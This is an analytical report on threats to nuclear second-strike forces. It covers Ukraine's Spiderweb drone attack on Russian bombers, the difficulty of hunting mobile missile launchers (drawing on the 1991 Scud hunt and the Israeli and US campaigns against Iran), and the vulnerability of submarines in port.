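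Later estimates differ on how many Tu-95s remain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which publishes the most widely used public estimates of nuclear arsenals, estimated that Russia had 52 in May 2025. Its table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, by Hans Kristensen and colleagues, lists 45 and attributes the loss of seven to the June attack. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's web page *Current status* lists 42, which would fit a loss of ten.

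Dividing each count by 117 gives a rough measure of how efficient the attack was.

| What the count includes | Aircraft | Aircraft per drone | Drones per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hit, according to Ukraine | 41 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Heavily damaged or destroyed, according to Jane's | 22 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Aircraft hit, according to American officials | 20 | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Destroyed, from imagery and official statements | 12 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
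| Destroyed, according to American officials | 10 | 0.09 | 11.7 |

On the imagery count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed. If the 117 drones include those in the truck that exploded, and 36 burned there, the remaining 81 destroyed one aircraft for every seven drones. Some pilots also attacked aircraft that other drones had already hit, so a larger share of drones reached a target than destroyed one.

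If each drone cost $3,000, all 117 would have cost about $350,000, or less than $30,000 for each aircraft destroyed, not counting the trucks and the undercover work.

### Why the lost share of the fleet ranges so widely

Estimates of the share of its bomber fleet that Russia has lost range from about 10 per cent to more than 70 per cent. They differ in which aircraft they count as lost, which they include in the fleet, and what period they cover.

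| Losses | Fleet | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 41 aircraft that Ukraine says it hit | about 120 bombers | 34% |
| About 20 bombers lost, an assumption based on Jane's count | about 110 bombers | 18% |
| 11 bombers destroyed | about 80 bombers able to fly | 14% |
| 11 bombers destroyed | 118 bombers on paper | 9% |
| 7 Tu-95s destroyed | 67 Tu-95s and Tu-160s | 10% |
| 24 Tu-22M3s lost since 2022 | about 33 combat-ready Tu-22M3s | over 70% |

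President Zelenskyy claimed that the operation had hit 34 per cent of the bombers that carry Russia's cruise missiles. That figure comes from dividing 41, the number of aircraft reportedly hit, by about 120, the size of the fleet before the war. It counts all 41 as missile carriers, although the SBU's own list includes a radar plane.

The next two figures leave out bombers that cannot fly. Many of Russia's bombers are more than 30 years old and short of maintenance. Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian analysis group, estimated that about 80 were operational, so the loss of 11 removed 14 per cent of the usable force. Trench Art suggests that the share could be as high as a third, because the aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes that half the fleet or less is combat-ready. But if half of the 118 bombers were combat-ready, the loss would be only 19 per cent. It would reach a third only if Russia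 had no more than 33 working bombers of all types.

Comparing losses with the number of working aircraft also assumes that the drones hit working aircraft. Hoffmann thinks they mostly did, since the bombers were not undergoing maintenance and some had fuel on board, a sign that their crews expected to fly soon. If so, Russia lost some of its best bombers, and comparing the losses with its total fleet on paper understates the damage.

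The 70 per cent figure comes from the Ukrainian publication Defense Express and covers only the Tu-22M3, over the whole war since 2022. According to bb.lv's *Russia has lost more than 70% of Tu-22M3 bombers* (2026), Defense Express assumed that every Tu-22M3 hit on the ground had been in working order and that Russia could repair none of them. This would leave nine or ten of the 41 aircraft nominally in service operational. Washington Examiner's *Putin's Backfire fleet is burning* gives the total lost as 24 and attributes about a dozen of them to Spiderweb, but the imagery supports four. If the 24 includes that dozen, counting four instead would reduce the total to 16 and the share to about half.

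Euromaidan Press' *Russia hides its cruise missiles inside drone swarms* (2026), from the same month, gives a far lower estimate of up to ten Tu-22M3s lost from an original 60, or about 15 per cent. The loss of Tu-95s and Tu-160s matters more for Russia's ability to retaliate against the United States, because FAS counts the Tu-22M3 among Russia's shorter-range, non-strategic nuclear forces. Losing seven of those 67 longer-range bombers is a loss of about 10 per cent, and losing ten would be 15 per cent.

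### What bombers contribute to Russian retaliation

Russia's bombers are dual-capable, meaning they can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. The crews that fire conventional Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukraine also train for nuclear missions, in which they would use the Kh-102, the nuclear version. Ukraine therefore could not destroy the bombers attacking it without also destroying aircraft that Russia could use in a nuclear war. Hoffmann contrasts Russia's bombers with the American B-1B, which the United States has made incapable of carrying nuclear weapons.

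These bombers' share of Russia's nuclear force depends on whether stored weapons are counted. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. That makes the bombers' share 11 per cent, the figure Hoffmann uses. CSIS attributes 586 of 2,832 warheads to the bombers, or 21 per cent, because it includes weapons assigned to them but stored away from their bases. The 2026 FAS table keeps the 586 but lowers the total to 2,606.

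A third method, the counting rule in New START, gives a much smaller share. The treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026, counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Sixty bombers would have used up about 4 per cent of that limit.

Weapons in distant storage would add little to a second strike after a surprise attack, so 11 per cent is more informative than 21. Even 11 per cent may be too high, because the 200 weapons at the bases are not normally kept on the aircraft, and arming the bombers would take hours or days. Russia's silo and submarine missiles already carry their warheads and can launch within minutes. Once in the air, a bomber may need hours to reach its target and must get past air defences.

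Russia could reduce these delays by keeping armed bombers in the air, which would wear out aircraft and crews, or by keeping them ready on the runway, which would require dependable early warning and communications. Starchak considers the second option virtually impossible for Russia, which has few warning satellites and no radars outside its territory. Lorenz and Piotrowski are less pessimistic and think that some bombers might take off before an enemy's missiles arrived. If a crisis developed slowly enough for Russia to load and disperse its bombers, they would contribute more to retaliation than they could on an ordinary day, so an attack like Spiderweb would also do more harm.

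Spiderweb also destroyed aircraft rather than nuclear weapons, and Russia still has enough aircraft for its weapons. The seven lost Tu-95s could have carried between 42 and 98 nuclear cruise missiles, depending on how many Russia had modernised. But *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* estimates that 54 of the remaining 60 Tu-95s and Tu-160s are operational. These could carry all 586 weapons, nearly three times as many as Russia keeps at the bomber bases.

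Even if the drones had destroyed every bomber, Russia would still have had about 1,600 deployed warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. In the threshold model of first-strike stability, the damage an attacker expects from surviving weapons (L1) and the temptation to strike first would hardly have changed.

### Whether the losses matter for deterrence

Hoffmann concludes that Russia probably did not see its second strike as threatened. He doubts that Russian planners ever expected their bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war, and thinks they rely on submarines and mobile launchers instead. Lorenz and Piotrowski reach the same conclusion, calling bombers the weakest element of Russia's nuclear force. Podvig gives bombers "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. He says the Soviet Union made them part of the force in the 1950s and 1960s because it was following the American example,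 not because it needed them for a second strike.

Those who attach more importance to the losses argue first that the bombers are hard to replace. Russia no longer produces the Tu-95 or Tu-22M3, only the Tu-160. It has some old airframes in stock, but restoring and upgrading them would be extremely expensive and take many years, according to an expert in RUSI's *The four ways Russia's defences failed in Ukraine's audacious drone attack* (2025). Starchak, writing in June 2025, put Tu-160 output at one a year, so replacing the seven Tu-95s would take at least seven years. A year later, Euromaidan Press counted four new Tu-160s since 2022.

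Russia also uses its bombers for purposes short of nuclear war. In *Justin Bronk comments on the latest deep strikes on Russia*, Bronk warned that heavy losses would make it harder for Russia to continue its missile raids on Ukraine while also flying the visible patrols that signal its nuclear strength to NATO and Japan. Lorenz and Piotrowski added that using bombers would let Russia signal that an attack was limited and not aimed at the United States, giving its leaders more control over a conflict before it reached an exchange of strategic missiles. With very few bombers, Russia would have fewer options between conventional war and launching strategic missiles. The two analysts did not think the losses of 2025 came close to this point, and they expected Russia to keep using bombers to intimidate NATO.

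Spiderweb also raised the concern that distance no longer keeps nuclear forces safe. Starchak thinks the operation showed that Russia's nuclear forces in general are vulnerable, and that similar attacks could target submarines in port or missile systems whose positions are known. He also fears that after losing part of its nuclear force, Russia might build up other parts without the inspections and data exchanges that New START once required.

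These arguments establish more about Russia's other uses for bombers and its confidence in its bases than about its second strike. Starchak himself writes that the losses are not critical to Russia's readiness to retaliate. The destruction of parked bombers is also weak evidence that submarines at sea or launchers hidden in forests are vulnerable. Lorenz and Piotrowski think that states without nuclear weapons can now plan attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they might suffer, but that such plans would depend mainly on missiles, air defence and intelligence, with drones as a supplement.

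Russia could absorb the loss because it had invested heavily in other delivery systems. A state with most of its nuclear weapons on aircraft at a few airfields could lose much more of its retaliatory force in a similar attack.

### Losses from June 2025 to December 2026

Ukraine has not repeated Spiderweb on the same scale, but Russia has continued to lose bombers. Euromaidan Press counted as many as 19 lost between February 2022 and June 2026, from an original fleet of about 125. Russia lost roughly a dozen of these on a single day. The count includes accidents, such as the crash of a Tu-22M3 near Belaya in June 2026 after an apparent mechanical failure.

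The best-documented attacks of 2026 took place at Engels-2, where a drone tore the tail off a Tu-95 on 19 July. Radio Liberty's investigative project Schemes published a satellite photograph of the damage, taken by the commercial company Planet Labs, according to DonPress' *Спутниковое фото пораженного Ту-95 в Энгельсе* (2026). Perković (2026), in *Satelitske snimke potvrdile*, notes that Russia lost the bomber even though it had built reinforced shelters and painted false aircraft on the tarmac.

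On 28 August another drone removed much of a second Tu-95's right wing. The main account of both attacks comes from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia's Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* summarises. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, but the satellite photograph of the first aircraft and Bronk's comments to the newspaper support the account. RUSI's *Ukraine is quietly destroying Russia's irreplaceable bombers* (2026) reproduces some of those comments. Analysts told *The Telegraph* that neither aircraft was likely to fly again. Subtracting both from the FAS estimate for 2026 would leave Russia with 43 Tu-95s.

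These attacks did not require Ukraine to smuggle anything into Russia. The drones had a range of about 2,000 kilometres and the base was roughly 800 kilometres away, so they could fly around the strongest air defences. Bronk added that Russia could no longer defend any single site as densely as before, even one as important as Engels-2. Such attacks are easier to repeat than an 18-month undercover operation, but they achieved much less. They destroyed two bombers in six weeks, leaving the defender able to move the rest, while the undercover operation destroyed 11 before Russia could react.

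In the most recent large claim, Ukraine's General Staff reported attacks on three MiG-31 fighters and two Su-34 fighter-bombers at Savasleyka air base on 24 and 25 November 2026, and said that it was still assessing the damage (Militarnyi, *Three MiG-31s and Two Su-34s Hit at Russia's Savasleyka Airbase*, 2026). The base is 650 to 700 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Some of its MiG-31s carry the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that can have a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

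In early December a Ukrainian monitoring channel argued from satellite images that fire had spread through the hangars at Savasleyka, and it listed three MiG-31s and one Su-34 as destroyed inside (Zoria 2026, *Hangars were meant to protect Russia's Kinzhal carriers*). Charter 97's *Спутниковые снимки* (2026) describes these losses as preliminary and identifies the MiG-31s as MiG-31Is, a newer version with a digital system that automates part of the preparation for launching a Kinzhal. The images are good evidence that the hangars burned but weaker evidence of what was inside, and the list of aircraft comes from one side in the war.

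Even if the list is correct, the attack did little damage to Russia's nuclear forces as a whole. The FAS table lists the MiG-31K, the older Kinzhal carrier, in a group of 292 shorter-range aircraft with about 488 nuclear weapons between them. FAS believes Russia stores those weapons away from the aircraft.

### The cost of moving the bombers

Russia moved bombers to more distant bases after Spiderweb, and in November 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that it was relocating them again, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. This is a Ukrainian official's account, but it is not especially flattering to Ukraine, since Ihnat stressed that the bombers could fly back to European Russia within half a day and prepare for another raid, and that Russia did not intend to retire them.

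Relocating the bombers makes raids slower and less convenient but does not prevent them. It also puts more flight hours on old aircraft, which matters for the Tu-22M3 because production of its engines ended in 1996, according to Euromaidan Press. But Russia needs few bombers for each raid. Frontelligence Insight estimated in 2025 that a typical salvo involved seven to 11. Russia has since learned to launch the bombers' missiles together with large numbers of cheap drones, which occupy Ukrainian air defences and help more missiles get through. Euromaidan Press concludes that the smaller fleet is hitting Ukrainian cities harder than the larger one did.

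Russia cannot simply leave its bombers in the Far East while it uses them against Ukraine. Engels-2 is one of the few bases equipped to operate and maintain them, and both Tu-95s hit in the summer of 2026, more than a year after Spiderweb, were there. Dispersal could also complicate the bombers' nuclear mission. If a bomber moves to an airfield that stores no nuclear weapons, it must fly to the weapons or have them brought to it before it can take part in retaliation.

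## Finding and destroying mobile missile launchers

A mobile launcher, unlike a heavy bomber, can stop in a forest, a tunnel or a lorry park, so even an hour-old photograph may not help an attacker much.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Suppose that a satellite spots a launcher and then loses it. If the launcher can drive in any direction at speed v, then after time t it could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. The area to search is

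π(vt)².

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres one hour after it is detected. This area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay makes it four times as large.

| Time since the last sighting | What might take that long | Area the launcher could be in | Length of road, if it stays on one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | A missile fired by a drone overhead | 1.4 sq km | 1.3 km |
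| 30 minutes | The flight of a long-range ballistic missile | 1,260 sq km | 40 km |
| 1 hour | A 180 km flight by a slow propeller-driven drone | 5,030 sq km | 80 km |
| 4 hours | The average gap between SkySat images | 80,400 sq km | 320 km |

Real launchers cannot go everywhere. One that carries a long-range missile may be too heavy for some bridges and soft ground, and too long for sharp bends. If it has to stay on a single road, after an hour the attacker has to search 80 kilometres of road instead of 5,000 square kilometres of country.

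An attacker that does not know where a launcher is could try a barrage, firing enough nuclear warheads to cover every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or leave them. A barrage against 100 launchers might therefore need 1,200 warheads even if each launcher stayed on one road, about three-quarters of the number that New START allowed each side to deploy.

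Knowing the crews' habits narrows the search much further. A launcher in its garrison is at a known location. Once it leaves, it may travel with guard, fuel and communications vehicles. These make it easier to see, and satellites can locate their radio signals. If the crew always uses one of 20 prepared hiding places and the attacker has found them all, the attacker needs to check only those 20.

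The defender can make the search harder again. A satellite may detect a launcher entering a tunnel without showing which exit it will use. Four convincing decoys for each launcher give the attacker five times as many apparent targets. Fetter and Sankaran think disguising the real launcher as something ordinary can be even more effective. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launch vehicle looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. There were hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads.

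### Satellites, radar and recognition software

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions coincide over land about 30 per cent of the time. They also checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker could therefore rarely photograph an entire nuclear force at the same moment.

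Radar works at night and through cloud. One type, synthetic aperture radar, uses the satellite's motion to imitate a huge antenna and produce detailed images. Another type detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes, so a launcher can avoid detection by stopping.

The price of radar satellites has fallen steeply. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 satellites for tracking launchers. The system would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers ground about a hundred times more slowly than those proposed in 2007, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A thousand at $10 million each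 would cost $10 billion, not counting launches or data processing.

People could not examine all the images from drones and satellites in time to act on them. The US military's Project Maven, launched in 2017, used software to identify targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. A later American research effort trained software to search satellite images for signs that North Korea was preparing to launch a missile.

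The main difficulty is that other vehicles vastly outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, so searching only the roads around one garrison would produce far fewer false alarms than searching a whole country. Adding a second sensor also helps. If radar or a drone's camera independently ruled out 99 of every 100 false targets, about one would remain for each launcher. But a good decoy might fool both sensors, in which case the second would add little.

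Fetter and Sankaran also describe a US Air Force test, reported in 2021, of missile-recognition software trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its own success rate at 90 per cent. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to accuracy today. Overconfidence is still a concern, because an attacker cannot test its software in advance on camouflage that the enemy is holding back for a war.

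The defender may also be able to trick the software. Researchers have altered images in ways that people cannot see but that cause neural networks to misclassify them. The same altered image often fools several networks, so a defender might not need access to the attacker's software. Fetter and Sankaran found no method that guarantees success to either side, but a disarming strike would have to work the first time. An attacker in a long conventional war can correct its mistakes, as the United States did in 1991, when the Patriot missile defence system needed 11 software modifications before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

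### What drones add, and what they need

The United States does not equip its nuclear missiles to receive new target locations in flight, because it fears that an enemy might interfere with the signal. A mobile launcher that drives away after a US missile is fired at it may therefore escape. A drone can keep watching the launcher, and an armed drone can attack it within a minute or so.

An attacker can also send many drones to search at once, but good intelligence can help more than dozens of extra drones. Suppose each drone flies at 150 km/h and watches a strip two kilometres wide, so that it searches 300 square kilometres an hour. One hour after the last sighting, the area in which the launcher could be is growing by about 10,000 square kilometres an hour, and the attacker would need 34 drones just to match that growth. If the attacker knows the launcher's road and direction, a single drone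 that sets out an hour after the last sighting will overtake it in about 22 minutes.

Agents can avoid the search by releasing short-range drones near a garrison before the launchers leave, much as Ukraine attacked bombers at their bases in Operation Spiderweb. This takes the same long preparation and carries the same risk of discovery.

A drone that watches from above has to survive in enemy airspace, send back video and stay up for many hours. The Osa quadcopter can fly for only 15 minutes, which is far too short. A drone with long endurance, good cameras and a satellite link is much larger and more expensive.

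### The Scud hunt of 1991

In the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from mobile launchers. The United States flew 2,493 missions to find the launchers without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher or its missile in Iraq, according to Time's *Iraq*. American pilots did destroy some fuel trucks and realistic East German decoys. When aircrews spotted a launch at night, they managed to target the launcher less than 20 per cent of the time, according to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*.

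During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials thought they were winning the hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers. The Los Angeles Times article *New Strategy May Bring End to Scud Threat* reported that launches had fallen from 35 in the first week to 18 in the second and four so far in the third. At a briefing, the US commander had shown film of an air raid that appeared to destroy at least three mobile launchers. None of these kills could later be confirmed, so falling launch rates and strike videos are weak evidence that launchers have been destroyed.

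In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green disputed the view, often put forward by scholars, that the Scud hunt shows mobile missiles are safe. They argued that the United States had put great effort into tracking mobile missiles and submarines during and after the Cold War, with more success than most analysts recognised. According to CSIS's summary, they also objected that the Scud hunt differed greatly from an attack on nuclear forces in both the intelligence available and the stakes. An account on the FAS website supports them, describing the hunt as an unplanned diversion of aircraft meant to placate Israel as much as to destroy Scuds.

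Long and Green give good reasons to think a well-prepared hunt would do better than the one in 1991. But tracking launchers in peacetime is easier than destroying them in a war, when their crews are trying to hide.

### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was a much better test of a prepared hunt. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it had hundreds of vehicles that could launch conventional ballistic missiles. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence, had smuggled drones into Iran, and had destroyed some of Iran's best air-defence radars in 2024. After a few days of war, Israel claimed that it had full control of the air and had destroyed 120 launchers, according to *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). CSIS puts this at a third of Iran's pre-war launcher force.

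The number of launchers destroyed may have been higher by the end of the 12-day war. Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage* summarises an article in which the analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda wrote that Israel had eliminated about half of an estimated 400 mobile launchers.

Iran made the hunt easier by keeping many launchers in large underground bases, which it calls missile cities. Israel had no weapon that could destroy the tunnels, so it bombed their entrances. *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a detailed account on the military blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, reports that this made the missiles in several western bases useless for the rest of the war. Crews that dug themselves out would have faced Israeli drones overhead. FPRI concludes that the missile cities failed because Iran did not disperse its launchers early enough.

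Israel also attacked the people and equipment needed to coordinate a response. Iran's missile commanders had gathered in one bunker outside Tehran, and Israel struck it in the opening hours. According to the blog, Iran had planned to fire about 1,000 missiles at once. Its first salvo came 16 hours after the attack began, and it fired only about 200 missiles that night and the next morning.

This was a major success in a conventional war, but it would have failed disastrously as an attempt to disarm a nuclear state. FPRI reports 50 to 60 identified missile impacts in Israel from roughly 500 missiles fired during the war. At that rate, about 20 of the first 200 would have hit Israel, and one nuclear warhead among them could have destroyed much of a city.

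### The campaign that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and continued their strikes until a ceasefire on 8 April. One of their main aims was to destroy Iran's ballistic missile force. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes an expert on Iran's missiles who said the launcher crews had "the most dangerous job on earth right now". It reports that when a launcher came into the open, its crew had only minutes to escape the drones and satellites overhead before a missile hit it.

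Early in the war, the Israeli Air Force said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers, a claim Fabian Hoffmann repeated in an article for CEPA, a Washington research institute. Later estimates differed widely.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | About two-thirds of launchers destroyed |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half still intact, possibly including buried ones |
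| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% operational, not including buried ones |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 75% of mobile launchers retained |
| Late May | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | About half lost |

The March figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which notes that the figure had barely changed after another week of heavy bombing. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported both April estimates in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, and the early May estimate comes from Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026). The last figure is from *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that sees a strong case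 for further strikes on Iran.

The two April estimates could both be correct if, of every 100 launchers, 25 were working, 25 were intact behind collapsed tunnel entrances and 50 were destroyed. The increase to 75 per cent in May is harder to explain, because digging out buried launchers would not account for it if the April estimate already included them. Iran may have repaired or replaced many launchers, or the earlier estimate may have been too low.

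The Israeli claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 300 launchers were two-thirds of the force, Iran began the war with about 450. That is more than the 400 it was thought to have before June 2025, when Israel supposedly destroyed half of them. Iran did try to rebuild its missile force after that war, and the estimates may also cover different launchers, since Israel tends to count only missiles that can reach its territory.

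All these figures except FDD's come directly from governments, and two of those governments were fighting the war. None is a public count of individual wrecks, like the counts analysts made of Russian bombers after Spiderweb. The evidence supports the claim that hundreds of launchers were destroyed, but it does not establish how many Iran had left.

Hoffmann estimates that Iran fired about 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days. US Central Command reported that launches fell by 86 per cent within four days, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hoffmann thinks the loss of launchers was very likely the main reason for the drop. Damaged communications also made it harder to coordinate large salvos, and FDD notes that Iran was saving its remaining missiles and relying more on drones.

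Iran's missile fire never stopped completely. Most of it seems to have come from mobile launchers rather than fixed positions in the underground bases, according to JINSA's *How Iran Keeps Firing Missiles Under Bombardment*. American intelligence sources told Britzky and colleagues that crews had some success firing and then moving away. They also thought the tunnels were a main reason more launchers had not been destroyed. A tunnel can protect a launcher but also keep it from firing for days or weeks.

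This difference matters to a nuclear state because a launcher that crews can dig out in a week still allows a second strike, although a late one. To prevent that strike, the attacker would have to keep every entrance closed until the war ended, and it could not be sure it had found them all.

In November 2026, American officials could still say only that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". An attacker this uncertain about a nuclear force would not know whether it had prevented retaliation.

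### How much of the hunting drones did

Large drones took part in both campaigns. In June 2025 Israeli drones, including the Heron TP and the Hermes 900, attacked about 500 targets of all kinds in Iran, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. A security source told the paper that the noise of the drones alone deterred some crews from preparing a launch. An executive of Elbit Systems, which makes the Hermes 900 and has a commercial interest in promoting it, claimed that the drone had helped find dozens of hidden launchers, according to Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025).

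The American campaign left more public evidence. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined more than 35 official strike videos and concluded that large drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper filmed most of them. The Reapers followed a target, often marked it with a laser, and either fired at it or guided a weapon released by another aircraft. The study deals mainly with air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* describes videos in which American weapons hit mobile launchers while they were moving.

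The drones relied on other forces to destroy launchers, so crediting them with a fixed share of the launchers destroyed would be misleading. A Reaper might find a launcher that a fighter then destroyed. Before that, other aircraft had to weaken the air defences, and intelligence officers had to work out where the drones should look. Hoffmann attributes much of the success to pre-war knowledge of Iran's launcher bases and dispersal routes. The drones mattered most at the end, when they kept a launcher in view long enough for it to be destroyed.

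These drones were not cheap either. A Reaper costs around $30 million, which would buy about 1,500 Shaheds at their lowest quoted price. By May the United States had lost more than two dozen Reapers, about 20 per cent of its stock, according to Outlook Business' *Iran reportedly destroys over two dozen US MQ-9 Reaper drones*. Most were shot down, even though American and Israeli aircraft dominated Iranian airspace. Israel had lost at least eight drones in June 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Israel lost at least eight drones in Iran*.

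The Iranian campaigns are therefore good evidence of what expensive, remotely piloted drones can do once other forces have made it possible for them to operate, but they offer much less evidence about cheap autonomous weapons. The closest example is the drones Israel smuggled in, but Israel's total of 120 launchers also includes those that aircraft destroyed. Cheap drones could one day do more of the surveillance because they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, but they would still need good sensors and a way to report what they found.

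### From Iranian launchers to nuclear ones

Russia and China would be much harder to search than Iran. Russia is about ten times Iran's size, and China is nearly six times. Fetter and Sankaran note that cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach nuclear targets inside either country, and most cheap drones are slower. CSIS points out that aircraft and drones can wait over a target area only if the attacker controls the air, which the United States could not count on in a war with China. FPRI's study of the 2025 war calls the Israeli strategy infeasible against China.

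Nuclear crews also have less reason to expose themselves. Iran's launchers had to come out repeatedly to keep firing in a war that lasted for weeks. A nuclear launcher may need to fire only once, and can hide until it receives the order. The attacker has to find nearly all the launchers before they fire, and cannot wear them down over 40 days.

38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026), an analysis from a website that specialises in North Korea, notes that nobody outside Iran knows how many launchers Iran had dispersed before the attacks or how well their crews had camouflaged them. In earlier wars, dispersed and camouflaged launchers survived well even when the enemy controlled the air. Iran's losses may therefore reflect its reliance on a few large bases more than the vulnerability of mobile launchers in general.

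Some differences favour the attacker. A state that feared nuclear retaliation would probably spend far more on finding launchers than Israel spent in Iran, and it could use nuclear weapons against them. Some nuclear launchers are also easy to find in peacetime. CSIS describes the garrisons of China's mobile intercontinental missiles as highly vulnerable, and in a model it uses, far more of those missiles would survive if China had already put them on high alert. Cheap drones would have their best chance in a surprise attack on a garrison before the launchers left. In a crisis, when a government has the most reason to fear an attack, the launchers might already be gone.

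Chinese military writers worried about this danger well before Spiderweb. The Irregular Warfare Initiative traces their concern to American precision weapons in the 1990s. The 2021 articles in the *PLA Daily* imagined swarms attacking both nuclear and conventional launchers before they could fire. After Spiderweb, analysts at the state news agency Xinhua wrote that such operations were becoming technically easier and that the distinction between front line and rear was fading. Chinese researchers have also discussed drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. The cable limits their range, so someone would have to launch them close to the target.

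These articles are evidence of Chinese fears but not of what drones can do, since Spiderweb did not test whether drones could find hidden vehicles. China has also built about 3,000 miles of tunnels for its missile forces. Iran's experience suggests that the number of usable exits may matter more than the length of the tunnels. A cheap drone carries too little explosive to collapse a strong entrance, but it could attack a launcher leaving a tunnel.

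North Korea is a closer match for Iran. FPRI rates its air defences as no better than Iran's and possibly worse, and North Korea also keeps missiles in underground bases. Unlike Iran, it has nuclear weapons. Its mountains would make it harder for its defenders to detect low-flying aircraft. It also has hundreds of mobile launchers, and in 2024 its army received 250 more for short-range missiles.

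North Korea may learn from the Iran war not to copy Iran's large bases. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) emphasises that dispersed launchers and underground depots kept attackers from destroying Iran's entire missile force. 38 North expects North Korea to build more launchers and decoys, and thinks it may spread its missiles among many smaller bunkers. North Korea might also send launchers into the field earlier in a crisis, perhaps as soon as American forces began to gather in the region. That would make the launchers harder to destroy, but the United States or South Korea might see it as an escalation.

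## Attacks on submarines in port

A ballistic-missile submarine survives by hiding at sea, but it also spends long periods at a pier, where an attacker doesn't have to search for it. Commercial satellites photograph the berths, and a submarine may stay at one for weeks. Its hatches, upper hull and sail (the tower that carries the bridge and periscopes) are above the water, and it can't steer away from an approaching weapon. The attacker's main difficulties are getting past the harbour's defences and doing enough damage.

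Damage far short of sinking a submarine may be enough to put it out of service. The crew's lives depend on the hull at depth, so a crack can keep the boat in port. A bent propeller shaft can do the same, and few shipyards can do the repairs. Euromaidan Press' *Even if Ukraine's explosive drone sub missed* cites an American submarine that needed four years of repairs after it hit an underwater mountain.

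### What would be left at sea

Navies keep their patrol schedules secret. The table gives round figures for about 2025, and some could be wrong by a boat or two.

| State | Ballistic-missile submarines | Usually at sea | Warheads on the boats at sea | Other nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8–10 | 700–900 | Silo missiles, bombers |
| Russia | about 12 | 1–2, perhaps more | 60–120 | Silo and mobile missiles, bombers |
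| China | 6 | about 1 | 12 or more | Silo and mobile missiles, bombers |
| France | 4 | at least 1 | about 80 | Aircraft with about 50 missiles |
| Britain | 4 | 1 | about 40 | None |
| India | 2–3 | often none | often none | Land-based missiles, aircraft |

Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are not known to run regular patrols with ballistic missiles.

If the United States lost every submarine in port, it would still have hundreds of warheads at sea. Russia would lose a much larger share of its fleet. If its 704 deployed submarine warheads are divided equally among a dozen boats, each carries about 59. If two were at sea, losing the other ten would remove nearly 590 warheads, a third of Russia's deployed strategic total and almost three times as many as it keeps at its bomber bases.

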